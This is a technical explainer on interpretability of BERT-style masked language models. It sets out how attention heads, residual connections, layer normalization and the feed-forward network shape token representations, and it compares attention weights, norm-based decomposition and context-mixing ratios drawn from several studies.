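# Measuring how individual components of masked language models alter token representations

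## Token representations and the parts of a BERT layer

A masked language model is a neural network that learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides of the gap. The best-known is BERT, which Google researchers released in October 2018. RoBERTa, from 2019, is a close relative. These models keep a vector (a list of numbers) for every word or piece of a word in the input, and each layer updates the vectors to reflect the surrounding words. The vector at a given point in the model is the word's representation at that point. Each layer has several parts that act on the representations in turn. To measure how one part changes a word's representation because of another word, we need to know exactly what the parts compute and in what order, and we need to define what it means for a change to be because of another word.

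### Tokens and masked-word training

BERT works on tokens rather than words. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a vocabulary of 30,000 WordPiece tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer one is split into subwords. For example, "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less", where the hash signs mark a piece that continues the same word. BERT also uses three special tokens. [CLS] opens every input, and its final representation is used to represent the whole input in classification tasks. [SEP] marks the end of a stretch of text, so the model can take two sentences at once. [MASK] stands in for a missing token.

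From here on, we use the example "Tokyo is the capital of [MASK].", from *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* by Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023). It has nine tokens, including the special tokens and the full stop. The target, with index $i$, is the token whose representation the layer updates, here [MASK] at position 7. The source, with index $j$, is the token whose influence on the target we want to measure, here "Tokyo" at position 2.

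Each token enters the first layer as the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the token, its position, and whether it belongs to the first or second sentence of the input. A [MASK] at position 7 therefore starts with the same vector in every single-sentence input. Any later difference between two such [MASK] vectors must come from the other tokens in their inputs, which makes [MASK] a convenient target to study.

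During training, a program picks 15% of the token positions at random. It replaces each chosen token with [MASK] 80% of the time and with a random token 10% of the time, and leaves it unchanged the other 10%. In Devlin and colleagues' example, "hairy" is chosen in "my dog is hairy", and the model receives "my dog is [MASK]", "my dog is apple", or the unchanged sentence. In all three cases, the model has to predict "hairy" from the final representation at that position by assigning a probability to every token in the vocabulary.

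The 80/10/10 split reduces a mismatch between training and later use. Ordinary text does not contain [MASK], but without the split the model would make predictions only at [MASK] during training. Devlin and colleagues argue that the model has to keep a contextual representation of every token, since any ordinary-looking token might be one it must predict. They judged the harm from random replacements to be negligible because these affect only 1.5% of all tokens.

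The masked language modeling objective sets different tasks at different positions. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) lists three: filling in a [MASK], replacing a token that does not fit its context, and reproducing a token that does fit, as most do. One would expect the surrounding text to matter more at [MASK] than at "capital", which the model only has to reproduce.

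### One representation through one layer

Most of the measurements were made on BERT-base, which has 12 layers, representations of $d = 768$ numbers, and $H = 12$ attention heads per layer. (BERT-large has 24 layers, 1,024 numbers and 16 heads.) Each layer is almost identical to the encoder layer that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Let the row vector $x_i$ be the representation of token $i$ as it enters the layer, and let $n$ be the number of tokens.

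The attention heads come first. Each head $h$ computes three shorter vectors for every token, a query, a key and a value, of $d_h = 64$ numbers each in BERT-base:

$$q_i^h = x_i W_Q^h + b_Q^h, \qquad k_j^h = x_j W_K^h + b_K^h, \qquad v_j^h = x_j W_V^h + b_V^h .$$

The matrices $W$ and the bias vectors $b$ are parameters that the model learned in training. This is *self*-attention because, as *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026) explains, queries, keys and values all come from the same input. The target's query and the source's key together fix an attention weight:

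$$\alpha_{i,j}^h = \frac{\exp\left(q_i^h \cdot k_j^h / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} \exp\left(q_i^h \cdot k_m^h / \sqrt{d_h}\right)} .$$

For a given target and head, the weights are positive and sum to one. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$, which is 8 in BERT-base, offsets dot products' tendency to grow with the number of dimensions. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large products push the softmax (the exponentials divided by their sum) into a region where gradients are too small to learn from.

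Query and key do nothing beyond setting the weight. What passes from "Tokyo" to [MASK] is the value vector, scaled by $\alpha_{7,2}^h$, and an output projection $W_O^h$ then maps it from 64 numbers back to 768. Over all heads and all sources, the attention output for target $i$ is

$$a_i = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{i,j}^h \, v_j^h W_O^h + b_O .$$

Vaswani and colleagues instead concatenate the heads' outputs and multiply the result by one large matrix. Splitting that matrix into $H$ blocks of rows gives the sum above, which has the advantage of a separate term for each pair of head and source. The sum includes $j = i$, so a token can also attend to itself. It covers tokens on both sides of the target, whereas GPT-style models exclude those to the right. Attention is the only step in the layer that combines vectors from different positions.

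Next, the first residual connection adds the original input back, giving $a_i + x_i$, and the first layer normalization rescales the result. For any vector $r$ of $d$ numbers,

$$\mathrm{LN}(r) = \frac{r - m(r)}{s(r)} \odot \gamma + \beta ,$$

where $m(r)$ and $s(r)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers within that one vector, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ means multiplication element by element. The outcome is

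$$z_i = \mathrm{LN}_1(a_i + x_i) .$$

Attention heads, residual connection and normalization up to this point make up the attention block.

The feed-forward network then takes $z_i$ alone:

$$f_i = g(z_i W_1 + b_1) W_2 + b_2 .$$

$W_1$ expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, the activation function $g$ acts on each of these separately, and $W_2$ brings the result back to 768. BERT uses the activation function $\mathrm{GELU}(u) = u\,\Phi(u)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. GELU is a smooth curve similar in shape to ReLU, $\max(0, u)$, which the original Transformer used and which still appears in many papers' descriptions of a BERT layer. Kobayashi and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the network holds about two-thirds of a layer's parameters. This is consistent with the counts for BERT-base, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ contain roughly 4.7 million weights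 and all the layer's attention matrices together contain 2.4 million.

Last come a second residual connection and a second layer normalization with its own $\gamma$ and $\beta$:

$$y_i = \mathrm{LN}_2(f_i + z_i) .$$

The second residual connection carries $z_i$, the output of the attention block, not the layer's original input $x_i$. The feed-forward block consists of the feed-forward network, this residual connection and the layer normalization that follows it. Its output $y_i$ becomes the $x_i$ of the next layer. From the second layer on, a measurement that lists "Tokyo" as a source therefore refers to the vector at position 2, which already contains some information from the other tokens.

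Many later models apply layer normalization before each component instead of after it. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang et al., 2020) calls BERT's order Post-LN and the alternative Pre-LN. A Pre-LN layer normalizes the input to the attention heads and again the input to the feed-forward network, while each residual connection adds the vector from before normalization. One extra normalization follows the last layer. Xiong and colleagues showed that gradients near the output are large in a newly initialized Post-LN model, so training has to begin with very small steps. Their Pre-LN models did not need this warm-up. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes Pre-LN as the current standard. BERT and RoBERTa are Post-LN and GPT-2 is Pre-LN, so "the effect of layer normalization" refers to different operations in these models. BERT rescales the sum of a component's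 input and output, while GPT-2 rescales only the input to the next component.

### Why the feed-forward network can shift the balance between tokens

The feed-forward network deserves study as well as attention. It processes each position separately, so at [MASK] it has no access to the vector at "Tokyo". But its input there, $z_7$, already combines parts that came from "Tokyo" and "capital" through the attention heads with a part from [MASK] itself, and the network can enlarge some of these parts and shrink others.

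As an invented example, suppose representations had two elements and $z_7 = (1, 3)$, with $(1, 0)$ coming from "Tokyo" and $(0, 3)$ from everything else. Let the feed-forward network multiply the first element by 4 and halve the second, with ReLU as its activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged. The output is $(4, 1.5)$. The part from "Tokyo" was a third as long as the rest before the network and is more than twice as long afterwards, although the network took no input from position 2. The activation function can also remove the part from "Tokyo" entirely, because it acts on the total. If "Tokyo" contributes $+1$ to a hidden element and the rest contributes $-3$, the total is negative, so ReLU returns zero and both contributions are lost.

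The feed-forward network can only reweight what attention has passed along. If no head passed anything from "Tokyo" to [MASK] in this layer or any earlier one, the network has no contribution from "Tokyo" to amplify. Kobayashi and colleagues found that, in the example sentence, the feed-forward network in the 12th layer of BERT-base does amplify this contribution.

### Attention maps, and three things a score can mean

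The usual way to display such findings is an attention map, an $n \times n$ table in which cell $(i, j)$ holds a score for how strongly source $j$ contributed to the output at target $i$. The example sentence gives a table of 81 cells, and the cell of interest is in row 7, column 2. Early work filled the cells with the attention weights $\alpha_{i,j}^h$. For instance, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found heads in BERT whose weights pick out the direct objects of verbs, or earlier mentions of the same person or thing, with high accuracy. However, a weight reflects only the match between query and key, and leaves out the size of the value vector and everything that happens after the heads. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore use the term for any table of this shape, even if its scores are not attention weights.

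The choice of score depends on which of three questions we want to answer, and a method that answers one may give no information about the others.

Decomposition measures how much of the output comes from each source by writing the output as a sum of vectors, one for each source, plus a remainder from the bias terms, and scoring each source by its vector. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed the vector's length as the score and called this norm-based analysis. The same approach can split the output of the heads, then of the attention block, then of the feed-forward network, and the resulting maps can be compared between components or between kinds of word pair. For the attention block, the split follows from the formulas once the attention weights and the standard deviation $s(r)$ are held at their values for that input. The activation function is nonlinear, so splitting its output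 requires choosing one of several possible rules.

One can instead measure how much the output would change if the source were missing. This requires an intervention, which means changing something in the model, running it again, and comparing the outputs. Value Zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), is the intervention of this kind most directly relevant to a single layer.

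An intervention and a decomposition measure different quantities, so they can correctly give the same source different scores. Suppose that, just before a layer normalization, "Tokyo" contributes a vector $t$ and all the other sources together also contribute $t$. The sum is $2t$, and a decomposition assigns half of the normalized output (leaving $\beta$ aside) to "Tokyo". Removing "Tokyo" reduces the sum to $t$ and halves its mean and standard deviation, so the normalized output does not change and the intervention gives "Tokyo" a score of zero. Real vectors are never aligned this exactly, but partial overlap between sources is enough to make the two scores differ.

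To find out what the output reveals about the source, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict some property of the text from its representations. Kobayashi and colleagues' 2021 paper cites one such result, in which Brunner and colleagues could predict an input token well from the vector at its position inside BERT, especially in the shallower layers. For the example sentence, a probe might try to tell from the vector at [MASK] whether the city was Tokyo or Paris.

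A successful probe would show that the information is in the vector, but not which component put it there, or even that this layer had any part in it, since the vector may have carried the name of the city from an earlier layer. A probe can also succeed on a very short contribution vector if it points in a distinctive direction. Probing is therefore a poor way to measure how much each part of a layer contributes, but it can still provide outside evidence on scores obtained by other methods, and *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* uses it that way.

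## Measuring what an attention head carries from one token to another

### Reading the attention weights

Researchers who first mapped attention weights took a large weight as a sign that the source token mattered to the target. In 2019, Clark and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens through BERT-base and recorded the weights of all 144 heads. Four heads put more than half of their weight, on average, on the token just before the target, and five put more than half on the token just after it.

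To look for grammar, Clark and colleagues treated each head as a ready-made classifier. For a given word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction. When BERT splits a word into several tokens, they summed the weights to those tokens and averaged the weights from them. They compared the predictions with the grammatical relations annotated in a collection of Wall Street Journal text. Their baseline picks the word at a fixed distance from the given word, using the best distance for each relation.

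| Relation | Best head (layer-head) | Accuracy (%) | Baseline (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Determiner and noun | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Verb and direct object | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessive | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition and its object | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifying a noun | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Picking the best of 144 heads for each relation inflates the scores a little, but hardly by 40 points. However, no single head did well at grammar overall, and for nouns that modify nouns, the best head was no better than always guessing the next word.

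Clark and colleagues also tested whether a head links a mention of a person or thing to an earlier mention of it. Head 5-4 identified a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for a rule that looks for the same main word and 69% for a fuller set of rules. The head's advantage over the same-word rule was smaller for proper names (73% compared with 67%) than for pronouns or common nouns.

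Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, sorted whole maps by their shape. They labelled about 400 maps by hand and trained an image classifier to label the rest. Many maps consisted of vertical stripes, where every target puts its weight on the same source, or diagonals, where each target puts its weight on a neighbour. They estimated that at most 32% to 61% of the heads, depending on the task they had fine-tuned BERT for, had irregular maps, which might reflect more than adjacency and special tokens.

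Kovaleva and colleagues also looked for heads that link words by meaning, such as "agitated" and "he" in "He was becoming agitated". Across 473 short sentences with annotated links, 2 of the 144 heads stood out, with average attention weights of about 0.20 and 0.21 on the linked words. They called this limited evidence. They also reported that disabling attention in certain heads improved fine-tuned BERT's results by up to 3.2 percentage points, so a clear pattern in a head's attention map does not guarantee that the head helps the model.

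Both groups found very large weights on the special tokens. In Clark and colleagues' data, more than half of the weight in layers 6 to 10 went to [SEP], although [SEP] occurs only twice in a passage and would get about 1/64 of the total if the weight were spread evenly. They thought it unlikely that [SEP] collects information about the whole passage for other heads to use, because the heads at [SEP] put over 90% of their weight on the two [SEP] tokens and so gathered almost nothing from the text.

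They proposed instead that a head puts its weight on [SEP] when its function doesn't apply to a token. For example, in head 8-10, direct objects put their weight on their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly put theirs on [SEP]. To check this, they computed the gradient of BERT's training loss with respect to each attention weight, which measures how much a small change in the weight would change the loss. From layer 5 onwards, the gradients for [SEP] were very small. So the largest weights in the model were among those that mattered least to its predictions, and one could not tell why from the weights alone.

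### From a weight to a contribution vector

The explanation is in the formula for the attention output, where each pair of head and source has its own term:

$$c_{i,j}^h = \alpha_{i,j}^h \, v_j^h W_O^h .$$

This is the contribution vector of source $j$ through head $h$. The vector $v_j^h W_O^h$, which we can call the transformed vector, is the source's value after the output projection. It depends on the source and the head but is the same for every target. Since the weight is a positive number, the length of the contribution is the weight times the length of the transformed vector:

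$$\lVert c_{i,j}^h \rVert = \alpha_{i,j}^h \, \lVert v_j^h W_O^h \rVert .$$

Ranking sources by weight gives the same order as ranking them by contribution only if the transformed vectors have similar lengths.

Suppose a head has two sources and its vectors have two elements. Source A has weight 0.8 and transformed vector $(0.1, 0)$, so it contributes $(0.08, 0)$, which has length 0.08. Source B has weight 0.2 and transformed vector $(1.5, 2)$, so it contributes $(0.3, 0.4)$, which has length 0.5. Although A has four times the weight of B, B's contribution is about six times as long. The head's output is $(0.38, 0.4)$, and most of it comes from B.

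Length is a better score than weight, but it reduces a vector with 768 elements to a single number and leaves out the direction of the contribution. The lengths of the contributions also do not add up to the length of the output. In the example, they sum to 0.58, while the output has length 0.55.

The value bias also slightly complicates the score above. Each value $v_j^h$ includes the same bias $b_V^h$, and the attention weights sum to one, so the bias adds the same vector, $b_V^h W_O^h$, to the head's output for every sentence. But the score divides this constant among the sources in proportion to their weights, so part of each source's score has nothing to do with what that source contains.

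### Large weights on short vectors in BERT

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi and colleagues applied this score to BERT-base. They used 992 of the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had released, so they could compare the two kinds of map on nearly the same data.

They first checked whether the lengths of the transformed vectors vary enough to matter. Within a head, the standard deviation of the lengths was on average 22% of their mean. Some heads varied far more. In head 4 of layer 2, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The vectors entering the layers varied less, by 12% on average, so most of the variation comes from the head's own matrices, which stretch some directions more than others.

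The maps of lengths looked entirely different from the maps of weights. [CLS], [SEP], full stops and commas had very large weights, as Clark and colleagues had found, but their contributions were generally small. Kobayashi and colleagues traced this to a negative relationship between the weight and the length of the transformed vector. In most heads, a large weight on [SEP] goes with a short vector, so the product is small. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for full stops and commas, and close to zero (−0.06) for all other tokens.

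Short transformed vectors also explain the tiny gradients. If the other weights stay fixed, raising $\alpha_{i,j}^h$ by a small amount changes the head's output by that amount times the transformed vector $v_j^h W_O^h$. When this vector is short, the output and the loss hardly change. This provided a mechanism for Clark and colleagues' idea that weight on [SEP] amounts to doing nothing.

In a running model, however, the other weights cannot stay fixed when the weight on [SEP] changes, because all the weights must sum to one. A head that puts 0.9 of its weight on [SEP] has only 0.1 left for everything else, so it adds very little from any token. [SEP] therefore affects the output by keeping it small. A map of contribution lengths does not show this effect, because it gives [SEP] a low score. Removing the value vectors of [SEP] would not show it either, because that leaves the weights unchanged.

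Kobayashi and colleagues asked whether common words in general have short vectors. They ranked words by frequency in a reconstruction of BERT's training data, with the most frequent word first, and averaged each token's attention weight and the length of its transformed vector over all 144 heads. The rank correlation between frequency rank and length was 0.75, so rarer words tended to have longer vectors. The correlation between frequency rank and weight was only 0.06. When they excluded special tokens, full stops and commas, the correlations were 0.69 for length and 0.28 for weight.

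The frequency effect complicates comparisons between kinds of word pair. Most names are much rarer than words like "the" or "of", so they will tend to get higher scores as sources simply because they are rare. A finding that heads carry more from names than from other words would mean little unless the other words were about equally rare. The correlation is an average over the whole model, though, and may be weaker or stronger in a particular head.

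### A test on word alignment

There is no outside standard for the BERT results that could show which score is right. Translation has one, because people can mark which words in a sentence correspond to which words in its translation. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a small Transformer to translate German into English, with six layers in the encoder (which processes the German) and six in the decoder (which produces the English). Heads in the decoder take their sources from the German sentence. When the system translates "Schüler" as "student", we would expect some head to carry a lot from "Schüler" at that point.

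They fed the decoder the correct translation one word at a time and, at each step, took the German word with the highest score as the match. They used attention weights as the scores in one run and contribution lengths in the other. They evaluated the matches by alignment error rate, which is lower when the matches agree better with the reference alignments.

The German word can be matched either to the English word the decoder has just taken in or to the one it is about to produce. Heads in the early layers focused on the translation of the word just taken in, and heads in the later layers on the translation of the word about to be produced. Contribution lengths gave fewer errors than attention weights in both cases. For the word just taken in, the error rate in the best layer was 25.0% with lengths and 29.8% with weights, averaged over five training runs. For the word about to be produced,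 it was 41.4% with lengths and 47.7% with weights. Two standard word alignment programs, fast_align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%.

Choosing the best layer directly requires reference alignments. Choosing the layer with the longest contributions on average does not, and that layer also gave 25.0% for the word just taken in. The same rule gave 83.0% for the word about to come, probably because it selects an early layer, which deals with the word just taken in. Long contributions show where a lot passes between tokens, but finding out what the transfer is for takes further work.

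Lengths did better because, as in BERT, many weights fell on a token whose transformed vectors were short, in this case the token that marks the end of the German sentence. A second system with eight heads per layer instead of four gave similar results, with 26.3% for lengths and 38.7% for weights in the best layer. This is good evidence that length is the better score for attention in general, but it comes from translation systems, and there is no comparable test for single heads in a masked model.

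### One head at a time or all heads together

Each layer of BERT-base produces 12 contribution vectors from "Tokyo" to [MASK], one per head. We can score each of them separately, or add the vectors and score the sum:

$$\Bigl\lVert \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_{i,j}^h \, v_j^h W_O^h \Bigr\rVert .$$

The lengths of individual heads' contributions can be very different from the length of their sum. Suppose that one head contributes $(0.3, 0.4)$ from "Tokyo" and another contributes $(-0.3, -0.3)$. Their lengths are 0.5 and about 0.42, but their sum is $(0, 0.1)$, with length 0.1. Each head appears to carry a good deal when measured alone, but the two largely cancel, so the layer as a whole adds very little from "Tokyo".

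Cancellation can only lower the score, because the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths, and the two are equal only when all the vectors point the same way. Attention weights cannot show cancellation because they are always positive. Averaging them over the heads of a layer, a common way to get one map per layer, treats equal weights from different heads as if they changed the target's representation in the same direction and by the same amount.

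Which score to use depends on the question. We have to look at heads separately to find the one that links direct objects to verbs. To find out how much "Tokyo" changes [MASK] through a layer's attention, we need the sum over heads, because only that sum reaches the residual connection and the feed-forward network.

In the translation test, Kobayashi and colleagues scored each layer by the length of the summed vectors. For BERT, they computed the length for each head and then averaged the lengths. Their BERT results therefore describe typical heads, and some of what those heads carry from ordinary words may cancel out within the layer.

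Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, describes a case where several heads are easier to understand as a group. Six of the 12 heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small spread their attention weight broadly over the preceding text, and the weights depend only weakly on which words that text contains. He split each head's attention weights into a part for the source token's position and a part for its content. This approximation typically moved only about 5% of the weight to the wrong tokens.

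The six heads cover similar stretches of text, so Gibson could merge them into one weighted sum in which each surrounding token adds an amount that depends on its identity and distance. Some elements in the hidden layer of the feed-forward network respond to this sum. One of them distinguishes British and other Commonwealth English from American English. The words "favour", "colour" and "London" push it in the opposite direction from "favor", "color" and "Texas". Studying the six heads one at a time could easily miss this, because the response depends on their sum. Gibson did not test a masked model, but the argument for summing also applies to BERT, because its feed-forward network also receives only the total.

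### What heads do beyond what token identity predicts

A head's contribution vector from "capital" to [MASK] might be long because of something about this particular sentence, or because the head adds much the same vector whenever the two tokens occur together. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, September 2026) distinguishes these cases by comparing a head's output with the output predicted from the identities of the tokens.

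The prediction uses two kinds of averages over a large body of text. The first is the average weight that a head puts on a source token type when it occurs together with a given target type. The second is the average transformed vector $\mu_t$ for each source type $t$. For a new text, the predicted weights $\hat{A}_t$ are the average weights for its tokens, rescaled to sum to one. The predicted output is $\hat{z} = \sum_t \hat{A}_t \mu_t$, which does not depend on word order.

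Let $A_t$ be the actual weight on type $t$ in this text and $u_t$ its actual transformed vector. The difference between the real output $z$ and the prediction then splits exactly into two parts:

$$z - \hat{z} = \sum_t (A_t - \hat{A}_t)\, u_t + \sum_t \hat{A}_t\, (u_t - \mu_t) .$$

The first sum comes from unusual weights, and the second from source vectors that differ from their average because earlier layers have adapted them to the context. Adler and colleagues score a head as one minus the cosine similarity between $z$ and $\hat{z}$, so the score is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction.

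In GPT-2 Small, the average score on ordinary web text was 0.29, of which 0.18 came from unusual weights and 0.11 from adapted vectors. The average rose to 0.46 on prompts where the model had to continue a sequence that appeared earlier. Replacing every head's output with the output predicted from token identity raised the loss on ordinary text by 2.36 on average, equivalent to dividing the probability of the correct next token by about ten. The part of the output that token identity does not predict is therefore essential to the model's performance. However, a high score does not prove that this part is useful, since sequences of random tokens also scored 0.29, partly because their combinations of tokens are so unlike normal text.

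Adler and colleagues also ranked all 144 heads by how far their average output for each target type differs from the prediction. The top twenty included three heads that continue repeated sequences and five that earlier research had linked to copying names. Heads that always put their weight on the previous token ranked near the bottom. In any one text, their weights are hard to predict without knowing the word order, but the errors average out over many texts. So a head can rank low by this measure and still carry long vectors from one token to another.

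All the models in this work predict text from left to right: GPT-2, Gemma 2, Llama 3, Qwen 3, Pythia, OLMo 2 and GPT-J. The method should also work on BERT because it needs only average weights and vectors, but the numbers may differ. [MASK] is the same token type whatever word it hides, so the prediction for it would have to average over every kind of missing word. We might therefore expect larger departures at [MASK] than at an ordinary word.

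Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) did include masked models in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, also from September. They tested two, BERT-base and XLM-RoBERTa-Large (a multilingual relative of RoBERTa), along with eight left-to-right models. They claim that words that carry little information by themselves, such as "he", take up more from the context than specific words, such as "Newton".

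To measure the information in a word, researchers put each of 800 words into 150 questions and recorded how far it shifted the model's answers from the average answer. They then placed every word in the same 128 sentence templates and compared the resulting vectors. If a word's vector varies a lot from sentence to sentence, the word takes up a lot from its context. In most models and layers, the vectors of more informative words varied less. Famous people's names were among the more informative words.

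Many of the 800 words do not fit all the templates, so Cho and colleagues repeated the comparison using only grammatical sentences, including for both masked models, and got similar results. Rare words might also look informative just because the model splits them into more tokens, so they ran another check using only words of exactly two tokens. They report this check for the eight left-to-right models but not for BERT or XLM-RoBERTa, so token count could still be affecting the masked models' results. This matters most for names, which BERT often splits.

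These measurements concern a word's whole representation, and other components besides attention may be responsible for how much it varies. For the heads themselves, Cho and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into input directions, output directions and a gain for each pair. Applied to the product of the value and output matrices, it gives the length of the vector that source $j$ supplies before weighting:

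$$\lVert x_j W_V^h W_O^h \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_m \omega_m^2 \, (x_j \cdot r_m)^2} ,$$

where $r_m$ are the input directions and $\omega_m$ the gains. Apart from the value bias, this is the length of the transformed vector in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. The decomposition shows where the length comes from: a source supplies a long vector if its representation lies along directions with a high gain.

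Representations of more informative words lay more strongly along the top three such directions in Llama 3.2-1B and in a fifth of the heads of Llama 3-8B. This fits the 2020 finding that rarer words have longer transformed vectors in BERT, since the informative words also tended to be rarer. The decomposition suggests that one head can do several unrelated things. In Llama 3.2-1B, Cho and colleagues found a head that linked words for holidays with words for seasonal events, and setting one gain to zero disrupted that link. Other directions in the same head seemed to concern locations.

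They used a language model to describe what each direction responds to, and they acknowledge that such tools can produce plausible descriptions even for random directions. The test with the gain is stronger evidence because it changes the model's behaviour. They report this analysis only for heads in Llama and Qwen models, but it needs little more than the model's matrices, so someone could repeat it on BERT. There it might show which properties of a name make its transformed vector long.

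## Including the residual connection and layer normalization

The residual connection adds the heads' contribution vectors to the target's existing representation, and layer normalization rescales the sum. If the vector already at [MASK] is very long, even a large contribution from "Tokyo" changes it little. In 2021, Kobayashi and colleagues therefore extended their norm-based analysis from the heads to the whole attention block.

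### Splitting the attention block's output by source

Let $c_{i,j} = \sum_h c_{i,j}^h$ be the contribution of source $j$ to target $i$ summed over heads. The heads' output is then $a_i = \sum_j c_{i,j} + b_O$. The residual connection adds $x_i$, the vector with which the target entered the layer. Since $x_i$ comes from the target's own position, it goes into the target's own term:

$$u_{i,j} = \begin{cases} c_{i,j} & \text{if } j \neq i \\ c_{i,i} + x_i & \text{if } j = i \end{cases} \qquad\qquad a_i + x_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} u_{i,j} + b_O .$$

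For [MASK] in the example sentence, the residual connection changes only [MASK]'s own term, which now contains both what [MASK] passes to itself through attention and the vector it started with. The terms for the other eight tokens are the same as in the attention heads' output.

Layer normalization is harder to split because it divides by the standard deviation, and the standard deviation of a sum depends on how its terms combine. For example, two terms with large standard deviations can nearly cancel and leave a sum with a small one. We can still subtract the mean from each term separately, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and we can also multiply each term by $\gamma$ separately.

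The solution is to compute the standard deviation once, for the complete sum, and divide every term by that number. With $s_i = s(a_i + x_i)$, the contribution of source $j$ to the output of the attention block is

$$z_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{u_{i,j} - m(u_{i,j})}{s_i} \odot \gamma ,$$

and the whole output is

$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} z_{i \leftarrow j} + \frac{b_O - m(b_O)}{s_i} \odot \gamma + \beta .$$

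The terms add up to exactly the vector that BERT computes. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes the same technique as widespread in research on the inner workings of Transformers. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) derives a version for Llama and Qwen models, which use a newer kind of normalization that divides by the root mean square without subtracting a mean.

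The last two terms come from biases and belong to no token. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) keeps both separate from the sources and omits the value bias from its formulas for simplicity. BERT does have a value bias, and we can either group its constant contribution with $b_O$ or leave it inside the value vectors. If we leave it there, most of it counts as coming from other tokens because they receive most of the attention weight.

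### The context-mixing ratio

With this decomposition we can ask how much of the output at [MASK] comes from the other tokens and how much from [MASK] itself. The context-mixing ratio compares the two lengths:

$$\rho_i = \frac{\bigl\lVert \sum_{j \neq i} z_{i \leftarrow j} \bigr\rVert}{\bigl\lVert \sum_{j \neq i} z_{i \leftarrow j} \bigr\rVert + \lVert z_{i \leftarrow i} \rVert} .$$

If the other tokens together contribute a vector of length 2 and the token's own contribution has length 8, the ratio is $2 / (2 + 8) = 0.2$. The formula adds the other tokens' vectors before measuring the length, so any parts of the vectors from "Tokyo" and "capital" that cancel each other do not add to that length.

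The standard deviation $s_i$ divides both lengths and drops out of the ratio. Layer normalization can therefore change the ratio only by subtracting the mean and multiplying by $\gamma$. Suppose we ignore the mean, and the token's own contribution is $(8, 0)$ and the context's is $(0, 2)$. If $\gamma = (1, 0.5)$, the context's length falls from 2 to 1 and the ratio from 0.2 to 0.11.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured the ratio in 32 variants of BERT and RoBERTa. They used text from four datasets, including film reviews (SST-2), sentence pairs (MultiNLI) and news text with annotated names (CoNLL 2003). They compared five ways of scoring, which give very different pictures of BERT-base:

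| Score | Mean context-mixing ratio in BERT-base (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Attention weights | 97.1 |
| Attention weights, assuming an equal split with the residual | 48.6 |
| Vector lengths, heads only | 85.2 |
| Vector lengths, heads and residual | 22.3 |
| Vector lengths, heads, residual and layer normalization | 18.8 |

A head that spread its weight evenly over 35 tokens would also put 97.1% of it on tokens other than the target, so the first figure is less dramatic than it sounds. Using lengths instead of weights lowers the ratio somewhat, as expected, because the special tokens have short vectors. The residual connection lowers the ratio by far the most, and layer normalization lowers it a little further. We know from the formula that this last drop comes from the mean and $\gamma$, which must shrink the context's contribution more than the token's own.

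A ratio of 18.8% means the token's own contribution is a little over four times as long as the combined contribution of all the other tokens. The ratio for the whole attention block is even lower in RoBERTa-base, at 16.2%.

The 48.6% is half of 97.1% because attention rollout assumes that the heads and the residual connection have equal shares of the output. Abnar and Zuidema proposed this method in 2020 for combining attention weights across layers. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* calls the assumption of equal shares unjustified. For BERT-base, it makes the context's share about two and a half times as large as the measured share.

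### Why the heads add so little

The main reason is that the two vectors added at the residual connection are produced in very different ways. From the second layer on, $x_i$ is the output of a layer normalization, which gives it a substantial length in every sentence. If $\gamma$ were all ones and $\beta$ all zeros, that length would always be $\sqrt{768}$, or about 28.

The heads' output does not necessarily have a similar length. Each head computes a weighted average of the sources' transformed vectors, and averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector. For example, the unweighted average of 16 perpendicular vectors of equal length is a quarter as long as each of them. The short vectors of [SEP] and cancellation between heads reduce the length further.

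Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that interaction between tokens affects BERT's intermediate representations less than researchers had assumed. They argue that this explains why other researchers could often discard the learned attention patterns without much loss of performance. It also helps explain why a probe can recover the original token from a vector deep inside BERT, since each attention block preserves most of its input.

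However, the ratio describes a single attention block, and a small share per layer can build up over 12 layers. The target's "own" contribution in layer 8 already includes what was mixed in from other tokens in layers 1 to 7. A contribution with a small norm can also have a large effect if a later component responds strongly to its direction. The ratio therefore shows that BERT changes each representation in small steps, not that it makes little use of context.

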